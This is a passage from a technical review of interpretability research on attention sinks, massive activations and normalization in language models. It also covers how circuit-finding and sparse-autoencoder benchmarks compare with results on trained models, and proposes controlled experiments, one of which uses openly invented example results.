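The second and third rows have much smaller activations but many sinks. The last row has few sinks but activations ten times larger than normal. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and large activations usually occur together because of standard design choices, not because the model needs both.

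Most of this is compatible with the rescaling hypothesis. An extra RMSNorm and a gate each give the model another way to control the size of a block's output, and both teams found that gated attention does no harm. Sun and colleagues didn't measure outlier dimensions separately. They give perplexity to only one decimal place, so they couldn't reliably detect a loss increase of 0.006, which would raise a perplexity of 10.1 to 10.16.

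The results for DyT conflict. It raised the loss by 0.25 in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a 29% increase in perplexity, but slightly lowered perplexity in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

The learning rate is a likely reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but without gated attention DyT diverged at 0.001 and worked only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both models. Too low a learning rate can itself hurt performance. When Sun and colleagues cut theirs to a quarter, the standard model's perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8. Normalization and its outliers may therefore mainly allow faster training, rather than being necessary in the finished model. Training Qiu and colleagues' standard model at 0.0005 would help settle this.

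### Does GPT-OSS have massive activations?

Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in GPT-OSS and no attention sinks on its real tokens, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both on the first token in the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. The sinks were strongest in the middle layers and alternated between stronger and weaker from one layer to the next.

Averaging probably explains much of the disagreement about sinks. GPT-OSS alternates between full-attention layers and sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to recent tokens, so in most of a long text the first token is out of reach in half of the layers. When Wang tested the 20-billion-parameter model on texts of 1,024 tokens, the first token received 0.3% of the attention on real tokens in the sliding-window layers and 6.4% in the full-attention layers, with 9–17% in six of the full-attention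 layers. If every head spread its attention evenly over the whole text, the first token would get about 0.7%. Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make a sink like this hard to see.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) gives further evidence that these sinks exist. Pushing the model's hidden state at layer 10 in one direction instead of the opposite raised the average sink strength in layers 11, 13 and 15 by 0.056. The increase appeared on all 30 test prompts.

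Averaging is a less convincing explanation for the missing massive activations, since a value of 1,000 in half the layers would still average about 500. The two teams also measured different things. Qiu and colleagues plotted individual entries, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the length of the first token's vector, which can also grow when many entries are moderately large. The input format may matter too, since Gemma 2 loses its massive activations without its BOS token.

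Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that massive activations might survive in GPT-OSS because its learned sink has no value vector. A real token that acts as a sink can add a constant vector to the residual stream through its value, but the learned sink cannot, so the model may still use the first token to supply a constant bias. In support of this, Su and colleagues report that models trained with an explicit learned attention bias developed neither massive activations nor sinks.

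Wang's measurements are consistent with this suggestion. In the six layers with the most attention to the first token, its value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so attending to it adds something to the residual stream. Wang interprets this as the model using the token's content. Checking whether the value vector changes between texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Learned sinks at MiniMax, and other recent designs

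Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tested a learned sink like GPT-OSS's in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Having a learned sink therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's first token is harmless. Perplexity didn't consistently improve, so MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design, which it uses in the released model MiniMax-M3.

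Models can also develop the same structure in different ways. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the attention sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned query bias, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position vectors, and the key weights. But models that lack any one of these parts still form sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Gemma 7B is unusual in that all its token vectors start out very long. It shortens the vectors of tokens other than BOS instead of lengthening the BOS token's vector.

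Kimi K3, a recent open model, also uses gated attention. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of its 93 layers have gated softmax attention, and the other 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax. The model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream. A layer takes a weighted average of all earlier outputs, with weights from a second softmax, instead of adding them up equally. These "attention residuals" undermine the assumption that a large value written by an early block stays in the stream until a later block cancels it. Direct logit attribution would also have to account for the weights, which can change from token to token.

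It's unclear whether attention residuals reduce outliers. In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) added them to Llama-3.2-1B and continued training. Attention sinks became stronger, and the largest activation rose from below 5 to as much as 28. The starting figure is surprisingly low, because Mao and colleagues found massive activations in the same model. Luo and colleagues may have measured different activations or left out the first token. Adding attention residuals to a trained model may also affect it differently than training with them from the start, as Kimi K3's developers did.

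## Testing whether a method validated on a clean network survives

Knowing which structures a model contains isn't enough to tell whether a particular method still works on it. Comparing the method's scores on testbeds and trained models shows whether the scores agree, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one structure at a time.

### Circuit finding on known circuits and in language models

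Gupta and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. Each method scores the connections between components, and the AUROC measures how well these scores separate true connections from false ones. The methods differ in how they compute their scores:

- ACDC patches connections one after another and measures the actual effect.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching's linear estimate to connections.
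- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps the model's behaviour with as few components or connections as possible.

ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC beat subnetwork probing with p ≈ 0.0004, whereas an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low scores of EAP and subnetwork probing to the models' unusually small gradients. If they are right, those scores reflect a peculiarity of the testbed.

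Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran a similar comparison on four trained language models. (MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.) Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores behaviour instead. It keeps a method's top-ranked connections, replaces the others with their values from a different prompt, and computes the faithfulness $f$, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains. It repeats this for circuits containing a fraction $k$ of all connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and computes two scores:

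$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk.$$

A CMD of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model. A high CPR means that the circuits strongly favour the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one InterpBench-style model with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The table compares AUROC on that model (higher is better) with CMD on trained models for the same task (lower is better).

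| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, patching in averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
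| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Plain EAP looks much better here than it did on InterpBench. By CMD, it equalled or beat both versions of EAP-IG on 6 of the 11 combinations of trained model and task. But by CPR, EAP scored only 0.26 on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen, close to the 0.25 or so that random scores would get, while EAP-IG (inputs) scored 1.63.

ACDC isn't in the benchmark. The most similar method tested, exact edge patching, was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

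Nine other methods have scores on GPT-2, Qwen and the known-circuit testbed. Their rankings on GPT-2 and Qwen are nearly the same (rank correlation 0.89). Their ranking on the testbed correlates less well with the rankings on GPT-2 (0.35) and Qwen (0.58). Nine methods are too few for precise correlations, but on these figures, a method's rank on one trained model is better predicted by its rank on another trained model than by its rank on the testbed.

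Most later methods have no reported score on the known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, but its results include no scores on the known circuit. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. One entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, so success on one trained model doesn't guarantee success on another.

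Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka Attribution* that their learned mask leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, although learned masks had looked weak on InterpBench. But the full model has a faithfulness of 1, so 5.6 means that parts of the model favor the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. Arora and colleagues themselves note that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it.

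### Sparse autoencoders on simulated and real activations

For SAEs, results on simulated data and on language models agree better. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest true feature. The best SAEs had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised logistic probes. Supervised methods also did better in Mueller and colleagues' tests on language models. In one test, the task was to find the part of the residual stream that stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Directions learned with supervision succeeded 76% of the time in Gemma and 74% in Llama, averaged over layers. Selected SAE latents succeeded less often (54% and 55%) than selected ordinary dimensions (63% and 69%).

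SynthSAEBench also reproduces differences between SAE designs:

- Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must be able to reconstruct the input alone, have the best latents but relatively poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, have the best reconstruction but poor latents.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.

The simulated data contains no strong version of any of the five structures, so these patterns can arise without strong versions of them. In language models, the patterns could still have additional causes. Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from the scoring, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each probe but counted an SAE latent as active whenever its activation was above zero.

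These comparisons are only as good as their scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models. On simulated data, he trained 35 SAEs and checked whether a higher benchmark score went with a closer match between latents and true features:

- **Sparse probing**, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept, passed. The rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87 on the main tasks when the probe used 16 latents.
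- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)**, which tests whether deleting some latents stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue, gave a correlation of +0.65 when it deleted 10 latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. With 10 deleted, it also scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)**, which tests whether deleting latents harms one concept's probe but not the others, had almost no correlation (−0.03) at its usual setting of 10 latents.

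The problem seen in the clean testbed also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a trained model. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

But a score's validity can depend on the simulated data. The correlation for SCR was +0.90 when Chanin made features vary more in strength and −0.10 when he made them active more often. Both figures are imprecise because each comes from only five trained SAEs.

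None of these variants added extreme tokens or a large offset, which matters for his advice to report explained variance by default. His Gemma SAEs excluded special tokens, which is enough to end PC1's dominance in that model but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where explained variance would still be nearly uninformative about the SAE.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate a cause

InterpBench models and language models differ in size, training, the number of tasks they perform and the number of features they represent. Mueller and colleagues held the task constant, but they scored methods by AUROC on the InterpBench model and by CMD on language models. This change alone could reverse a ranking. EAP that patches in averages beat ordinary EAP on the known circuit and lost to it on GPT-2. However, CMD replaces connections with values from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same, as ordinary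 EAP does.

A circuit from the literature isn't a reliable substitute for ground truth either. Gupta and colleagues checked the accepted circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small and found that some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it.

Information flow routes keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It did as well as EAP-IG (inputs) on the known circuit but worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Massive activations can't fully explain this failure, because Llama also has them on arithmetic, where the method beat random scores (a CMD of 0.22 versus 0.75). They may still contribute, since a few huge dimensions can dominate similarity measures.

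### Adding one structure to a testbed

A controlled experiment keeps the testbed, the method and the scoring metric fixed, and adds one structure at increasing strength. At zero strength, the method must reproduce its original score.

| Structure | What to add | Strength | Score to watch | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | A constant in one dimension of every vector | γ | Share of dead latents | Deaths rise along the predicted curve |
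| Massive activation | One long, constant vector per sequence | Its length relative to ordinary tokens | Explained variance and F1 on ordinary tokens | Explained variance rises although F1 doesn't |
| Dense feature | A signed variable on every token | Its variance | F1 on the original features | The variable uses up latents and active places |
| Attention sink | A constant added to BOS's attention score | Size of the constant | Attribution patching's estimate divided by the exact effect | The ratio falls toward zero |
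| Normalization | Division by $s(x)^{\alpha}$ before the output, where $s(x)$ is the vector's scale | α, from 0 to 1 | Error of direct logit attribution | The error grows from zero |

Simon and colleagues have published the experiment in the first row, using planted offsets. The other four rows are proposals.

We can calculate some of the results in advance. Suppose we replace one SynthSAEBench sample in 128 with a constant vector. If the vector is 10 times as long as an ordinary sample, it accounts for about 44% of the variance, and if it is 30 times as long, 88%. An SAE that leaves 20% of the ordinary variance unexplained would then leave 11% or 2.4% of the total variance unexplained. We need the experiment to find out whether F1 also changes.

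In the normalization example, the component that direct logit attribution missed raises the scale from 3 to 5. At normalization strength α, this lowers the logit by a fraction $1 - (3/5)^{\alpha}$, which is 0 at α = 0, 23% at α = 0.5 and 40% at α = 1. Direct logit attribution assigns the component no effect at any of these strengths.

Adding the sink can stop the model from performing its task, because raising the BOS token's attention score shrinks the head's output. The experimenter therefore also has to scale the output back up, or retrain the model, before testing any method on it.

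### A worked example with an always-on variable

This proposed experiment tests whether a variable that is always present makes an SAE worse at finding other features. It uses SynthSAEBench and SAEs with 4,096 latents, of which 25 can be active per sample.

The test adds $x\,d$ to every activation vector, where $d$ is a new random direction and $x$ is uniformly distributed between $-a$ and $a$. The variance of $x$ is $a^2/3$, so setting $a$ to 4.2, 8.5 and 17 gives variances of about 6, 24 and 96, or roughly 1%, 3% and 11% of the total. The score is the average F1 on the original features.

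**Controls.** Adding a variable also adds variance, which could hide other features whether or not the variable is always on. Three controls separate the possible causes:

1. Add a sparse variable along the same direction with the same mean and variance. For $a$ = 8.5, it is zero on 95% of samples and either +21.9 or −21.9 on the rest. The covariance matrix of the data is then the same as with the always-on variable.
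2. Train supervised probes for the original features on the same data. If they still work, the information is still there. They should, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with any feature. Even $x$ = 8.5 therefore adds only about 0.3 along a feature whose usual strength is 4 to 5.
3. Allow 26 active latents instead of 25, with and without the added variable, to test whether the SAE merely lost a place.

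With five random seeds per condition, this takes 55 SAEs and, at up to 20 minutes each, about 18 hours on one GPU.

**Decision.** Fix the threshold before looking at the results. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds, a t-test with five seeds per condition can detect a difference of about 0.006. Here are invented results for $a$ = 8.5:

| Added variable | Active latents | SAE F1 | Probe F1 |
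|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.820 | 0.974 |
| Sparse | 25 | 0.818 | 0.973 |
| Always on | 25 | 0.800 | 0.973 |
| None | 26 | 0.819 | 0.974 |
| Always on | 26 | 0.817 | 0.973 |

Adding the always-on variable lowers F1 by 0.020, well above the threshold. Adding the sparse variable lowers it by only 0.002, so added variance isn't the cause. When the SAE is allowed one more active latent, the effect of the always-on variable also shrinks to 0.002. The SAE therefore still works on data with this structure if it has an extra active latent for the variable.

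If the sparse variable had done as much damage as the dense one, the experiment would give no reason to blame density. If the extra place hadn't helped, the next step would be to count the latents that point along $d$, since the SAE may have split the variable among many of them.

### Removing one structure from a trained model

The opposite experiment removes a structure from a trained model's activations, or from the model itself, and reruns the method. This tests whether the structure affects the method's results at the strength it has in the trained model.

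Editing only the activations given to the SAE is cleaner because it leaves the model unchanged. Delisle and Tan subtracted PC1 from these activations, and Simon and colleagues subtracted the mean. Both edits fixed most of the problem in the affected models.

In Delisle and Tan's comparison of ten models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had little to correct. Without correction, 87% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds in the 2B model, where PC1 holds 78% of the variance, and 92% recurred in the 9B model, where PC1 holds 70%. Across all ten models, fewer of these latents recurred when PC1 held more of the variance (a correlation of −0.93).

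Even after PC1 was removed, only 44–68% of latents across the whole SAE dictionary recurred. PC1 therefore explains why unstable latents rise to the top of the ranking, but not why so many latents are unstable.

The damage also depends on the method. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 6% of the top 50 latents recurred for TopK SAEs, compared with 97% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Testing one SAE design therefore can't show whether massive activations harm SAEs in general.

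The results of changing the model itself are harder to interpret because the rest of the network can adapt. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2, which fixed direct logit attribution but not attribution patching. They also fine-tuned a control model with normalization intact to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of more training.

A similar test for attention sinks is only a proposal. It would compare attribution patching with exact patching in Sun and colleagues' models with and without gated attention. If sinks cause attribution patching to miss many components, it should miss fewer in the gated model, which has far fewer sinks. The two models may solve a task with different circuits, so the comparison would need to cover many heads and tasks.

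Removal also needs a control, because removing any direction changes the data. One control is to remove an equal number of other directions, as in the test of Gemma's dense latents.

### The objection that added structure is artificial

A planted constant is much simpler than an outlier dimension in a trained model. The model's later layers have adapted to the outlier, often by giving it a tiny normalization gain, and a simulated dataset has no equivalent. Structures also occur together in real models, where a massive activation, normalization and an attention sink can form one mechanism. A method could therefore fail on the planted version and work on the real one, or the reverse.

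The best reply to the objection that planted structure is artificial is that results on it can predict how real models behave. Simon and colleagues' formula for dead latents worked on planted offsets and also predicted which real layers would have the most dead latents. The artificial setup did cause some error, because the real data had heavy tails, but they could measure and explain it.

This reply works best for SAEs, which take the activation vectors directly as input, so how a constant got into those vectors makes little difference. It is weaker for attribution methods, because their results depend on how later layers respond. For example, planting a sink with a value vector of zero doesn't test what happens when the model uses the sink to add a bias.

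Adding two structures separately and then together would show whether they interact. The experimenter could also train InterpBench-style models with normalization and long inputs, and see whether massive activations and attention sinks develop on their own. Structures that develop this way would be more natural, but the experimenter could not set their strength, and they might not appear in such small models.
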